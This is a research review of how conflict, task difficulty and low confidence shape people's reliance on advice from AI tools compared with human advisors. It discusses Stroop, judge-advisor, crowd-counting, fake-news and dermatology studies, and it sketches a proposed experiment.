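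The feeling that conflict produces could also push people toward the machine's advice. Goller and colleagues discuss earlier research in which people felt good after responding correctly to a conflicting stimulus. If the tool's answer resolves the conflict, a doctor may credit the tool with her relief. In Goller and colleagues' own experiments, however, people still judged a character more negatively after a conflicting Stroop word, even when they had responded to the word first.

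### Conflict as a trigger for thinking

Other researchers think the unpleasant feeling has a function. In a review, Dignath and colleagues call this the affective signalling hypothesis. On this account, conflict produces a bad feeling, the brain registers it, and attention sharpens in response. Dreisbach and Fischer likewise suggest that the experience of unpleasantness motivates people to adjust. The feeling that might put a doctor off a tool could therefore also make her examine its advice more closely.

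A related theory comes from research on reasoning puzzles. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, revises the familiar division between quick intuition and slow deliberation by proposing that quick thinking can produce more than one intuition, including a correct one. If one intuition is much stronger than the others, the person gives that answer. If two are about equally strong, she feels less certain, and she starts to deliberate once her certainty falls below a threshold. Cortial and colleagues, in *Reconceptualizing Metacognitive Experience in Dual‐Process Reasoning*, argue that emotion helps trigger this deliberation.

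Deliberation should make people more selective about when they follow the machine, without necessarily changing how often they follow it. Suppose a tool contradicts a doctor on 20 films and is right on 10 of them. When she decides quickly, she switches to the tool's answer on 5 of the films where it is right and 5 where it is wrong. When conflict makes her think, she switches on 8 where it is right and 2 where it is wrong. Her switch rate is 50% both times, but her over-reliance, the share of wrong advice she follows, falls from 50% to 20%. An experimenter who recorded only the switch rate would conclude that conflict had no effect.

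But people do not always use the extra thinking to find the right answer. *The Dual Process model* explains that someone who fails to override her stronger intuition may spend the time justifying it. The doctor would then defend her first reading more firmly and reject the tool's advice even when it was correct.

A more basic difficulty is that people must notice a conflict before it can have any effect. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* cites studies that found no sign that people noticed conflicts when working on syllogisms, which are short logical arguments. It argues that whether someone has the correct intuition can vary by person and by problem.

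### Avoiding mental effort

People may accept a machine's answer to avoid the effort of thinking. The best recent evidence that people avoid conflict to save effort comes from the card-deck experiments by Ileri-Tayar and colleagues. Participants chose between two decks 180 times. After each choice they did 12 trials of a Stroop task, naming a drawn animal while ignoring a word printed over it. The word matched the drawing on 10 of the 12 trials in one deck and on only 2 in the other. The 86 students chose the mostly matching deck 56.6% of the time, and 54 of them chose it more often than the other.

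People may have preferred the mostly matching deck partly because they finished a round with it about 0.4 seconds sooner. Weighted by the actual mix of trials, response times averaged about 846 milliseconds with that deck and 883 with the other. The researchers argue that speed cannot explain the preference, because their averages show slower responses with the mostly matching deck (876 milliseconds against 862). But those averages give matching and mismatched trials equal weight, although the decks contained them in very different proportions.

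In a companion experiment with 64 students, both decks had six matching and six mismatched trials, but one switched between the two types nine times per round and the other only twice. The students chose the deck with fewer switches 57.8% of the time. Speed is a less likely explanation here, because their average speed was nearly the same with both decks. Their preference suggests that people also avoid having to adjust their attention, even when the amount of conflict is the same.

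The preference for less conflict is not very robust. It was not reliable in a third experiment, with 120 students, where the decks differed less and only 30% of choices led to any Stroop trials. It returned when 130 people did a task with rows of arrows and a stronger contrast between decks. They chose the decks with less interference 56% to 61% of the time, depending on the pair. Across the experiments, most participants could not say how the decks differed, only that one "felt easier" or "felt smoother".

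Choosing an easier deck is different from following advice. The participants chose which conflicts to face next but still had to answer every trial themselves. A doctor who consults a tool already faces a conflict and has to decide whether to use the tool's answer or her own. Neither deck was a wrong choice, but accepting bad advice can harm a patient.

People trying to save effort may follow the machine or ignore it, depending on whether they have already answered. If the doctor has not yet answered, copying the tool is probably easiest. In a judge-advisor experiment she has already given an answer, so leaving it unchanged may be easier than working out how far to move. Checking the tool's reasons could take more effort than doing either. Lee and See make a similar point about automation in general, that people may leave it off if the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit. Dignath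 and Eder (2015) describe conflict as a signal that teaches people what to avoid, which could include a tool that keeps contradicting them.

### Passing on responsibility

A hard choice can also be stressful because the person may regret it or have to answer for it. She can reduce that stress by letting somebody else decide, or by following a machine's recommendation so that the decision is not entirely hers. Conflict should therefore increase reliance on the machine's advice, especially when the consequences are serious and other people will judge the result.

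The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann treated this as one of several ways of coping with the stress of a decision. Mann and his collaborators later used a questionnaire to measure four of them, which Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Passing the Buck to AI*. Vigilant people search for information and weigh it carefully. Hypervigilant people search hurriedly and anxiously. Buck-passers leave the decision to others, and procrastinators put it off. Everyone is capable of all four but tends to favour one, so the same conflict could lead one doctor to study a tool's explanation and another to copy its answer. Mei and colleagues found that people more inclined to pass the buck sought an AI's answers more often and spent less time on its explanations.

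Responsibility can also make people keep control. Wiczorek and Meyer cite one experiment in which participants took more advice when the task was important, and another in which, as the risk rose, participants did more of the work they shared with a machine by hand. They suggest that people see themselves and the machine as a team. Someone who thinks this way may give some weight to a poor system's advice because it is there to help, but still overrule a good system because she feels she ought to contribute. A torn doctor may therefore be more likely to let the tool decide if she thinks the hospital would blame her more for ignoring it than for following it.

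### Discrediting the advisor

When a machine causes the conflict by disagreeing, people can end it by deciding that the machine is no good. If a doctor reports a fracture and a tool marks the film as normal, the clash should cause cognitive dissonance if she considers both herself and the tool competent. She can change her answer, which means admitting a mistake, or lower her opinion of the tool. The second option is probably more tempting once she has committed to her answer, particularly in front of colleagues. *Partner or Rival?* (Ansari and Ghasemaghaei, 2026) reports an experiment with 432 employees in which greater conflict with an AI increased dissonance and aversion to the AI.

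A lower opinion of the tool is not proof of dissonance, because disagreement can be real evidence that a tool is poor. Suppose the doctor thinks it equally likely that the tool is good, and right on 90% of films, or mediocre, and right on 60%. If she is 95% sure of a fracture, a good tool would contradict her with a probability of

0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.14

For a mediocre tool the figure is

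0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.41

After the contradiction, she should lower the chance that the tool is good from 50% to 0.14/(0.14 + 0.41), or about 25%.

If she had thought a fracture was 50% likely, both tools would have been equally likely to contradict her. She would then learn nothing about the tool's quality from the disagreement, so her opinion of it should stay the same. An experimenter could use this to separate dissonance from sensible inference. If people who thought both answers were equally likely, but had to choose one, still think less of a tool after it contradicts them, they are probably protecting their answer rather than learning about the tool.

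### Telling the accounts apart

Several of these processes could operate at once. If avoiding effort raised the switch rate by ten percentage points and an unpleasant feeling lowered it by ten, people would seem unaffected by conflict. Two accounts can also predict the same change in reliance for different reasons, so experimenters need to measure more than reliance.

| Account | Predicted effect of conflict on reliance | Observation that would count against it |
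|---|---|---|
| Statistical weighting | More if people doubt themselves, less if they doubt the machine | Reliance changes although people's estimates of both error rates do not |
| Trust against self-confidence | More, once self-confidence falls below trust | People keep working alone after rating the machine above themselves |
| Unpleasant signal | Less | Ratings of the machine fall, but ratings of a neutral picture shown at the same moment do not |
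| Deliberation | More for good advice, less for bad | Torn people think for longer but accept just as much bad advice |
| Effort avoidance | More if copying the machine is easiest, less if keeping one's answer is | Torn people follow the machine more even when doing so takes extra work |
| Responsibility | Usually more | The effect is just as large when answers are anonymous and have no consequences |
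| Dissonance | Less, after the machine contradicts a committed answer | People think equally little of the machine whether or not they had committed to an answer |

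## Does conflict from an unrelated task change trust in a machine?

Suppose the doctor plays a Stroop game on her phone for two minutes, then opens an X-ray and the hospital's AI tool. The mismatched colour words contain no information about the film, her own skill or the tool, so she has no good reason to follow the tool more or less than usual. If her reliance on it changes anyway, the game must have had a lasting effect on her, such as a bad mood, sharper attention or lower confidence. Conflict from the X-ray itself can't show this, because it is also a sign that the film is hard to read.

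Searches of medical and computer-science databases and the wider web, using nine different wordings, found no experiment that creates conflict in one task and then measures reliance on a machine in another. Research on mood or fatigue among users of automated aids may include such an experiment under a different name. Some of the closest studies involve conflict but no advisor, others involve advice only from people, and those with machines examine mental load instead of conflict.

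### Conflict and liking for a product

In *The Stroop Task Influences Product Evaluations*, a picture of bottled water appeared for one second after each correct response. One brand always followed matching words and the other always followed mismatched words, 20 times each. The participants were Dutch, and neither brand had ever been sold in the Netherlands. At the end, participants rated both brands from 1 to 9 before saying whether they were thirsty.

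The ratings did not differ reliably across the whole group (5.8 for the brand that followed matching words, 5.5 for the other). But the 35 people who said they were thirsty rated the first brand 6.7 and the second 5.8. The other 31 rated them 4.8 and 5.2, a reversal that could easily be due to chance. The paper's explanation is that conflict changes how people judge a real product only when they have a use for it. By analogy, conflict might lower a doctor's opinion of the tool only when the doctor badly needs an answer. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from one subgroup of one study and the experimenters did not control who was thirsty. The evidence for the effect on abstract shapes is stronger, since it appeared in 10 of the 11 studies by Damen and colleagues.

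People seem to have disliked one brand because they linked it with conflict, not because they were in a bad mood. Both brands appeared in the same session in random order, so a general bad mood would have lowered both ratings. Playing a Stroop game before work would not create such a link with an AI tool. Liking is also different from trust, and even more different from reliance.

### Anxiety and advice from people

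The best-known evidence that a state unrelated to the task changes how people use advice concerns anxiety. In *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012), 102 students guessed the weights of three strangers from photographs. They then watched either a film scene of a mountain-climbing accident, to make them anxious, or a documentary about fish. Before guessing again, they could ask to see another participant's estimates. Of the anxious students, 90% asked, compared with 72% of the others. Among those who asked, the average weight of advice was 0.55 for the anxious students and 0.39 for the others.

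A second experiment, with 127 students, added a film clip that made people angry. Anxiety again raised the weight people gave to advice, but anger lowered it. Anxiety and anger both feel bad, so this result counts against the idea that conflict reduces reliance simply because it feels bad. The researchers propose that anxious people feel uncertain and lose confidence in their own judgement, while angry people feel certain and gain it. Self-confidence ratings did fall with anxiety and rise with anger.

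Anxious people also became less selective about whose advice they used. In a later experiment, the researchers told 118 students that their advisor had been accurate either 80% or 50% of the time. Calm students gave the better advisor's advice a weight of 0.34 and the worse advisor's 0.11. Anxious students gave them weights of 0.56 and 0.60.

One of the eight experiments also came close to testing conflict. The researchers had all 122 participants do 20 Stroop trials between the anxiety manipulation and the advice, to measure how well people were processing information. Mismatched words slowed the anxious participants more, but the size of a person's slowdown did not reliably predict how much weight they gave the advice after controlling for anxiety. Because everyone saw ten matching and ten mismatched words, the experiment can't show what the conflict itself did. If half the participants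 had seen only matching words, it would have directly tested whether conflict changes how much weight people give human advice.

These results need independent replication before anyone builds on them. Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in May 2025, following allegations of academic misconduct and an internal investigation of her work (GBH News, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025). Gino denies any misconduct (Byrne, *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*, 2025). The Many Co-Authors project publishes her co-authors' answers about who collected the data for joint papers. For the anxiety paper, both co-authors said that Gino was involved in collecting the data for five of the eight experiments and that they did not know whether she was involved in the other three. Neither has the data needed to reproduce any of the results. The entry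 contains no allegation against the paper.

The wider evidence on mood and advice comes largely from the same researchers. Gino and Schweitzer (2008), in *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love*, found that unrelated gratitude made people more trusting and more receptive to advice, while unrelated anger made them less so. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives anxiety, gratitude and anger as examples of unrelated states that affect advice taking.

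Other researchers' studies of stress have produced less consistent results. The economist Lubomír Cingl put 140 people through either a stressful procedure or a neutral one. Cortisol, heart rate and a mood questionnaire confirmed that the stressful procedure worked, but it had no detectable effect on how much weight people gave to other people's decisions. *To trust, or not to trust?* found that stress reduced trust overall in a money game with a partner, but that individual differences in bodily reaction predicted increased trust.

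If the anxiety results hold up, anxiety raises reliance on advice by lowering self-confidence. Stroop conflict hardly changed self-confidence in the experiment by Guzda and colleagues, even though participants were rating their confidence in their Stroop answers. Confidence in a later, unrelated judgement would probably change even less, so a Stroop game seems unlikely to raise reliance in the way that anxiety may. Failing a set of trick questions might raise it more, but it would also give people real information about their ability, so the conflict would no longer be uninformative.

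### Mental load with robots and chatbots

Two studies of mental load among people working with robots reached opposite results about trust.

In *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), 54 people built a pyramid of ten blocks with a robot arm that ran partly by itself and partly under their keyboard control. In the easiest session they could see the blocks directly, while in a harder one they had to rely on camera images. Trust in the robot rose when the load was high. But people who can't see the blocks well have good reason to value a robot that can place them. Participants also earned substantially more in the high-load session, which may have improved their opinion of the robot. One measure of trust was the dictator game, in which a person divides money with a recipient who has no say, so it probably captures generosity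 as much as trust.

Ahmad, Bernotat and colleagues (2019), in *Trust and Cognitive Load During Human-Robot Interaction*, found that trust ratings fell as load rose. Participants played a memory game of matching pairs and could ask a robot for help, which was wrong either 3% or 50% of the time. The researchers estimated load from pupil size rather than assigning people to different levels of it. The robot's errors could explain the link, because bad help could make the game harder to follow and the robot less trustworthy. Ahmad and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Biros, Daly and Gunsch in which people under high load trusted an automated system less but kept relying on it. A robot study that measures trust therefore cannot replace a study of reliance.

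*Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (Voorter, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, examined whether people followed a chatbot's advice. It analysed the choices of 71 people, nearly all aged 18 to 24, in a simplified version of an existing investment game. In each round, they saw another player's last three moves and then a piece of advice, and chose whether to go in or stay out. The advice supposedly came from ChatGPT in half of the rounds and from another participant in the rest. People made 16 advised choices without a time limit and then 16 with a timer. Neither the timer nor the source of the advice reliably changed how often people's choices matched the advice, and the effect of the timer did not differ between the two sources.

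This is weak evidence that load has no effect. The timed rounds always came second, so practice could have offset the effect of time pressure. By the thesis's own calculation, the study needed at least 104 people. No question afterwards measured how pressed people had felt. Participants gave no answer before seeing the advice, so those who chose the advised option might have chosen it anyway. The timer ran during the advised choices, so the load did not come from an unrelated task.

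### The missing experiment

A direct test could take its outline from the anxiety experiments and replace the film clips with colour words. It might run like this.

1. The participant guesses the weights of 20 strangers from photographs and rates her confidence in each guess.
2. She does a block of 40 colour-naming trials. In the conflict block, half of the words name a different colour from their ink. In the no-conflict block, none of the words name a colour.
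3. One photograph returns with her first guess and an advisor's number. Half of the participants read that the number comes from an algorithm, and the other half that it comes from a person. The numbers are the same for everyone, and some are close to the true weight while others are far off.
4. She gives a final guess and rates her trust in the advisor. The next block then begins, and conflict and no-conflict blocks alternate in an order that varies between people.

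The two blocks must be equally hard and last equally long. In the bottled-water study, people took about 4.5 seconds longer in total to respond to 20 mismatched words. An experimenter could print the neutral words in fainter ink until people were as slow and made as many errors as in the conflict block, and start trials at fixed intervals. Neutral words are a better comparison than matching words, which can raise liking by themselves. Only half of the words in the conflict block should clash, because people adapt when nearly all the words do. Asking people how torn they felt would show whether the conflict block still caused more conflict after these adjustments.

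The experimenter should measure confidence a second time, after the Stroop words and before the advice. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* (Wang and Du, 2018) found in three studies that confidence and trust together predicted how far people discounted advice, so measuring only one could hide the reason for a change in discounting. But a rating takes several seconds, and the unpleasant feeling from a Stroop word may fade within a second. The experimenter could collect the second rating on half the trials and show the advice immediately after the words on the rest.

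The test would need far more people than the robot and chatbot studies had. If conflict shifts reliance on the algorithm by 0.3 standard deviations of people's change scores and does not change reliance on the person, about 175 people in each group, or 350 in all, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Account | Confidence in first guess | Trust rating | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
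| Statistical weighting | No change, since the words carry no information | No change | No change, unless people wrongly come to doubt their guesses |
| Trust against self-confidence | Lower, if conflict matters at all | No change | Higher among people whose confidence drops below their trust |
| Unpleasant signal | No change | Lower | Lower, mainly when the advice appears at once |
| Deliberation | No change | Closer to the advisor's real accuracy | Higher for good advice, lower for bad |
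| Effort avoidance | No change | No change | Lower if conflict is more tiring than the matched block, since keeping the first guess is easiest |
| Responsibility | No change | No change | No change, since a colour word leaves nothing to answer for |
| Dissonance | No change | No change | No change, since the advisor contradicts people equally after both blocks |

None of these accounts alone predicts that labeling the advisor as a person or an algorithm will matter. If conflict changed reliance on both equally, the effect would be about advice in general rather than machines in particular. If it changed reliance only on the algorithm, each account would need a further assumption, such as that people judge an unfamiliar kind of advisor more by how they feel at that moment.

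The two shifts also need careful comparison, because reliance on algorithms and on people may start at different levels. Suppose the starting weights are those Logg and colleagues found, 0.45 for an algorithm and 0.30 for people. If conflict cut both by a third, reliance would fall by 0.15 for the algorithm and 0.10 for people, so the effect would seem larger for the algorithm. The experimenter would have to decide in advance whether to compare absolute or proportional changes.

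## Do people follow machines more when a task is hard or their confidence is low?

Unlike a series of Stroop words, a blurred X-ray gives a doctor a reason to rely on an AI tool, since she is more likely to misread it and may well know that. Researchers have studied hard tasks and low confidence far more than conflict, and most of their experiments have found that people follow advice more when they are unsure. It is less clear whether being unsure increases reliance on machines more than reliance on human advisors. None of the experiments varied conflict separately from difficulty.

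### Hard pictures and identical advice

*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three online experiments in which about 1,500 people guessed the size of crowds in photographs. Each participant saw five easy and five hard pictures, with crowds of 15 to 5,000 people. Every easy picture was one corner of a hard picture, enlarged to the same size.

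Participants made a guess, saw a number, and guessed again. In the first experiment, half of them read that the number came from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" and half read that it was the average guess of 5,000 people. The number was always the true count.

Bogert (2021) explains in *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms* why the advice had to be identical under both labels. Most people overrate their own judgement, so someone who ignores an algorithm may be overconfident rather than suspicious of algorithms. Overconfidence should reduce reliance on the advice equally under either label, so any difference in reliance must come from the label.

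The 530 people analysed in the first experiment were less accurate and slower on hard pictures, and rated their confidence about 0.6 points lower on a four-point scale. They also relied more on the advice, with its weight rising by 0.13 for the crowd's number and 0.17 for the algorithm's. Someone whose first guess was 1,000 people too low would move their guess about 130 closer to the crowd's number on a hard picture than on an easy one, or about 170 closer to the algorithm's.

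Reliance on the algorithm rose by 0.036 more than reliance on the crowd when pictures were hard rather than easy (the interaction of source with difficulty; 95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.068). The other two experiments produced almost the same figure (0.038 and 0.037), so the difference is probably real, but it is small. Reliance on the crowd rose nearly four-fifths as much as reliance on the algorithm, so people followed the machine more on hard pictures mostly because they followed any advice more.

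In the first experiment, the label also mattered on easy pictures, where people gave the algorithm's number 0.11 more weight. In the second, 514 people saw both labels in turn and reliably preferred the algorithm only on hard pictures.

Earlier results were mixed. Bogert and colleagues cite Logg's group, who found that difficulty didn't affect algorithm appreciation, and a forecasting study in which people relied on algorithms less as the task got harder. They argue that their own experiments varied difficulty more strongly and precisely.

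The paper's printed formula for the weight of advice doesn't account for direction, so a move away from the advice would count as a move towards it. The paper also mentions discarding values below −1, which that formula can't produce, so the actual analysis may have kept the direction.

### Why a machine might gain more from difficulty

Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, offer a possible reason for the algorithm's small extra gain. In their first experiment, 113 people watched an agent, supposedly either a person or a robot, decide which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. They then rated how confident the agent seemed, from 0 to 100. They rated the robot's confidence at 54 and the person's at 46, although both performed equally well.

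Harder trials lowered these ratings for both the human and the robot, but less for the robot. People seem to expect a machine to stay fairly sure when weaker evidence would make a human unsure. If they also expect the machine's accuracy to drop less, they would have more reason to prefer its advice on hard questions.

In the fifth experiment, which tested reliance directly, 52 participants chose a patch, saw the choice of another participant or a computer algorithm, and could then reverse their own. The advisor disagreed on 36% of trials, and people switched on 30% of those. They switched more often on harder trials, and the odds of switching were about four times as high when the advice came from the algorithm. Colombatto and Fleming do not report whether difficulty raised switching more for one advisor than for the other, so the experiment does not show that the preference for the algorithm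 grows as the task gets harder.

Difficulty increased switching only when the first choice was wrong. With two options, advice that contradicts a wrong choice must be right, so people apparently accepted more good advice on harder trials without accepting more bad advice. That would be encouraging, but it needs checking against the data because the coding described in the paper's methods, taken literally, would reverse the effects of both difficulty and first-choice accuracy. The researchers presumably recoded these variables but do not say so.

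### Doubt about one question and doubt in general

People can doubt a particular judgement or doubt their judgement in general. *Humans and Algorithms Detecting Fake News* (2022) separates these two kinds of low confidence. In a Dutch laboratory, 110 people, mostly students, judged whether news articles were real or fake. After each judgement, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and could then ask for an algorithm's opinion and change their answer. Nearly everyone judged 15 articles, so the researchers could compare each confidence rating with that person's average.

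When people were one point more confident than usual about an article, their odds of following the algorithm fell by more than half. Their average confidence made no reliable difference to how often they followed it. If Ana usually rates her confidence at 2 and Ben rates his at 4, these results imply that they follow the algorithm about equally often, but that each follows it more when less confident than usual.

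This may explain why Wiczorek and Meyer found no link between self-confidence and reliance. Their 80 students inspected pictures of products and decided whether to pass each one or sort it out, first judging 60 pictures alone and then 200 with an automatic aid. They rated their confidence in the unaided judgements only once, after all 60. A single rating can show who is confident in general, but not which decisions a person doubted, so the experiment is weak evidence against the idea that doubt about a particular decision increases reliance. It also only partly supports a role for trust. Trust in the aid correlated at 0.31 with how far people went along with its "pass" signals, but not reliably with its "sort out" signals.

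General confidence may affect whether people ask for advice more than whether they follow it. In the fake-news study, people who were more confident on average tended to ask less often, although this narrowly missed statistical significance. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) report a similar pattern in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*. In their first study, 200 people planned four events, including a camping trip and a staff retreat, and could choose to view a plan written by ChatGPT. People who rated themselves as worse planners in general asked for the AI's plan more often, but these ratings were largely unrelated to how closely they copied it.

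People's confidence about the particular event predicted both whether they asked for the AI's plan and how closely they copied it. They requested it for 81% of events, and did so more often when they were less confident in themselves or more confident in the AI. Among those who asked, lower self-confidence also went with closer copying, but the link was weak. A drop of one standard deviation in self-confidence went with a rise of only 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale of how similar the wording of their plan was to the AI's.

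In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) had 223 dermatologists rate 24 skin lesions from "definitely benign" (0) to "definitely malignant" (100), before and after seeing an AI's rating. Here too, more confident doctors gave the advice less weight. Doctors who trusted the AI more relied on it more, and confidence did not change the strength of that link.

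But the researchers inferred the dermatologists' confidence from their ratings instead of asking about it. They counted ratings of 0–20 and 80–100 as confident and everything between as unsure. They used the same rating as the starting point for calculating the weight of advice. The AI's ratings always lay 15 to 25 points from one end of the scale, so a confident doctor who agreed with the AI was already close to its rating and had little room to move towards it. This may explain some of the link between confidence and reliance.

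None of these studies raised or lowered confidence experimentally, so something else could explain the link. For example, people may expect an algorithm to do well on the same articles that leave them unsure. Advice can also change confidence. In a second study with 300 people, Colombatto's group randomly assigned some participants to see the AI's plans. Among those who saw them, people who started unsure ended up more confident than similar people who worked alone, while people who started sure ended up slightly less confident. The researchers describe this as a boost to self-confidence, but the advice made no difference for people with average initial confidence.

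### A habit of passing decisions on

Mei and colleagues studied buck-passing, the habit of leaving decisions to others. Their 810 volunteers filled in Mann's decision-making questionnaire, then judged ten statements about nutrition, such as "Pregnant women should be eating for two". For each statement, they could click to see ChatGPT's answer. People who scored high on buck-passing clicked on 33% of statements, compared with 25% for people who scored low.

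Nobody measured or varied how torn participants felt about any statement, so the study cannot show that buck-passers find decisions more stressful and turn to the AI to escape the conflict. They may have clicked because they wanted to save effort or doubted their knowledge. Anxiety is another possible reason, since buck-passers also tended to score high on hypervigilance, the hurried and anxious style of deciding (a correlation of 0.59).

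A test of conflict would have to give the same people two equally hard sets of statements, only one of which brings competing answers to mind. If buck-passing is a response to conflict, people who score high on buck-passing should click more on that set than on the other, and the difference should be larger than it is for low scorers. A general preference for letting others decide would raise their clicks equally on both sets.

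### Is it a mistake to lean on advice when unsure?

Following advice more when one is unsure is often sensible. The variance-weighting formula for numerical estimates gives the machine more weight as a person's own errors grow, and a similar rule applies to yes-or-no questions. If the doctor is right with probability p and the tool with probability q, and their errors are independent, then when they disagree

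chance that the tool is right = q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

| Film | Doctor's accuracy | Tool's accuracy | Chance that the tool is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Hard for the doctor only | 60% | 80% | 73% |
| Equally hard for both | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Harder for the tool | 60% | 50% | 40% |

The doctor is equally unsure about all three hard films, but she should prefer the tool's answer on only one of them. Although her doubt is a sign that she may be wrong, she can't tell from it whether the tool is any better. A poor image often makes a film hard for both of them.

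In the fake-news study, people were right about 64% of articles before advice and the algorithm about 67%. The formula predicts that the algorithm would be right in 53% of disagreements, and the published figures imply about 55%. Always following the algorithm would have helped only slightly. The difference was much larger for the dermatologists, who classified 63% of the lesions correctly on their own, compared with 79% for the AI. The formula therefore predicts that the AI would be right in 69% of disagreements, and the actual figure was 71%.

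The published results also make it possible to work out how often people took good and bad advice.

| Study | Switched when the advice was right and they were wrong | Switched when the advice was wrong and they were right |
|---|---|---|
| *Humans and Algorithms Detecting Fake News* | About 45% of 338 cases | About 41% of 280 cases |
| Küper and colleagues | 10% of 1,384 cases | 14% of 569 cases |

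Neither group was good at telling right advice from wrong. People in the fake-news study followed right and wrong advice almost equally often, and their final accuracy was only 66%. The dermatologists gave up correct answers slightly more readily than they corrected wrong ones. Their accuracy still rose by about one percentage point, because the AI had far more chances to correct an error than to cause one.

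The doctors' main mistake was using the advice too little. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate, and adopting its answers would have made them right on 79% of lesions instead of 65%. The scoring exaggerates the loss somewhat, because it counted any rating from 41 to 60 as wrong, including ratings from doctors who were undecided.

Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment shows that feedback can help people use good advice. Students working alone judged about 81% of products correctly, if we convert their scores into percentages and assume that they did not favor either answer. An aid that was right 90% of the time raised this to about 84%, or to 89% when students learned after each decision whether they had been right. But an aid that was right only 70% of the time lowered their accuracy to about 79%, with or without feedback, because they still gave it some weight.

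Difficulty can also make bad advice harder to recognise. In the third crowd-counting experiment, half of the advice was double the true count. On easy pictures, people gave correct advice about 0.11 more weight than doubled advice when it came from the crowd, and 0.15 more when it came from the algorithm. If the published coefficient follows the coding given in the methods, this gap shrank by 0.146 on hard pictures, so people gave wrong advice about as much weight as correct advice. This is plausible because people can easily see that a picture of 15 people does not contain 30, but few can tell a crowd of 4,000 from one of 8,000.

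Following a wrong number does not always make the final answer worse. Suppose someone guesses 600 for a crowd of 1,000, sees the doubled figure of 2,000 and gives it a weight of 0.4. Her final answer is 1,160, which is much closer to the truth than her first guess. A study of over-reliance should therefore report how accurate the final answers were as well as how much weight people gave to bad advice.

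People may also stop looking for what the advice leaves out. In their second study, Colombatto's group removed three important steps from each of the AI's plans. People who saw these plans wrote more complete plans overall, covering 56% of the steps in a model answer compared with 44% for people working alone. But they included only 18% of the removed steps, while people working alone included 25%. The researchers assigned the advice at random, so they can attribute both differences to it.

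In the nutrition study, bad advice seems to do much more harm. When ChatGPT's answer was wrong, people judged 23% of statements correctly if they had looked at it and 57% if they had not. When it was right, the figures were 90% and 84%. But people chose when to look, and they probably looked more often when they found a statement hard. They would have done worse on those statements anyway, so the comparison probably exaggerates the harm of wrong answers and understates the benefit of right ones.

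### Why a hard task is not the same as conflict

Someone guessing the size of a crowd of 3,000 is probably not torn between two numbers, because many numbers seem equally reasonable. A striped pattern too faint to see supports neither answer, and the same is true of a photograph hidden by visual noise. News articles and skin lesions are more likely to make people consider competing answers, but the researchers did not check whether this happened.

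Making a task harder can also affect how much people disagree with the advice and what they think of the algorithm. In the first two crowd-counting experiments, the advice was always correct, so people who made larger errors also started further from it. Hard pictures therefore came with more disagreement as well as more doubt. Participants could probably also see that counting thousands of people suits a computer, which would raise their opinion of the algorithm regardless of their confidence in their own guess.

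Statistical controls do not separate conflict from doubt. When Bogert and colleagues controlled for confidence, accuracy and other factors in their first experiment, the effect of difficulty on the weight of advice fell from 0.150 to 0.081. The remaining effect could include conflict, but it could equally include doubt that the four-point confidence scale was too coarse to record.

Experimenters could separate the two states by asking doctors to rate how strongly a film suggests a fracture and, separately, how strongly it suggests a blood vessel. A doctor who is torn might answer 80 and 80, and one who can make nothing of the film might answer 10 and 10. A single scale from "vessel" to "fracture", like the one the dermatologists used, would put both doctors at 50. Researchers could then choose films that doctors misread equally often and with equal confidence, and compare how much doctors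 rely on the AI when they are torn with how much they rely on it when they have no idea.

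## Does conflict between a quick and a considered answer lead people to think or to defer?

Someone who is drawn to "10 cents" in the bat-and-ball puzzle but suspects it is wrong can work the answer out or ask a chatbot. Reasoning researchers have mostly studied people who had nobody to ask, so most of their experiments can show whether conflict leads people to think, but not whether they would have preferred to defer.

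### Does conflict make people think?

*Increasing conflict between intuitions triggers deliberation* describes an experiment in which 263 people worked on base-rate problems. In some problems, the description alone suggested two answers. For instance, a shy man who tells jokes on stage might be a librarian or a comedian. The group sizes supported one answer or the other. Everyone saw all six versions of the problem.

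When there was more conflict, people gave more weight to the group sizes, were less confident and took longer. This fits De Neys's proposal that people start to deliberate when two intuitions are about equally strong.

However, people may rely more on group sizes for a simpler reason. A description that fits both occupations carries less information, so the group sizes should count for more even if nobody thinks any harder. Suppose a group contains 900 librarians and 100 comedians. If the description fits comedians nine times as often as librarians, the man is equally likely to be either. If it fits both equally often, the chance that he is a librarian is 90%. The longer response times are better evidence of deliberation, but people may also be slow because it takes longer to choose between two evenly matched answers.

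Thinking for longer doesn't always change the answer. In *The influence of conflict monitoring on meta-reasoning and response times*, people were slower and less confident on conflict problems whichever answer they gave. In the model from *What makes us think?* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2015), someone who notices that her quick answers clash may use the extra thinking to overturn her first answer (decoupling) or to find reasons for keeping it (rationalization).

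### Puzzles with a chatbot at hand

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people, including a small extra online sample. Each person tried seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, all with a tempting wrong answer. Most participants had ChatGPT in a window beside the puzzle and could consult it as often as they liked, or not at all. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each time with a short, confident explanation.

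Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps reasoning, as when using a calculator.

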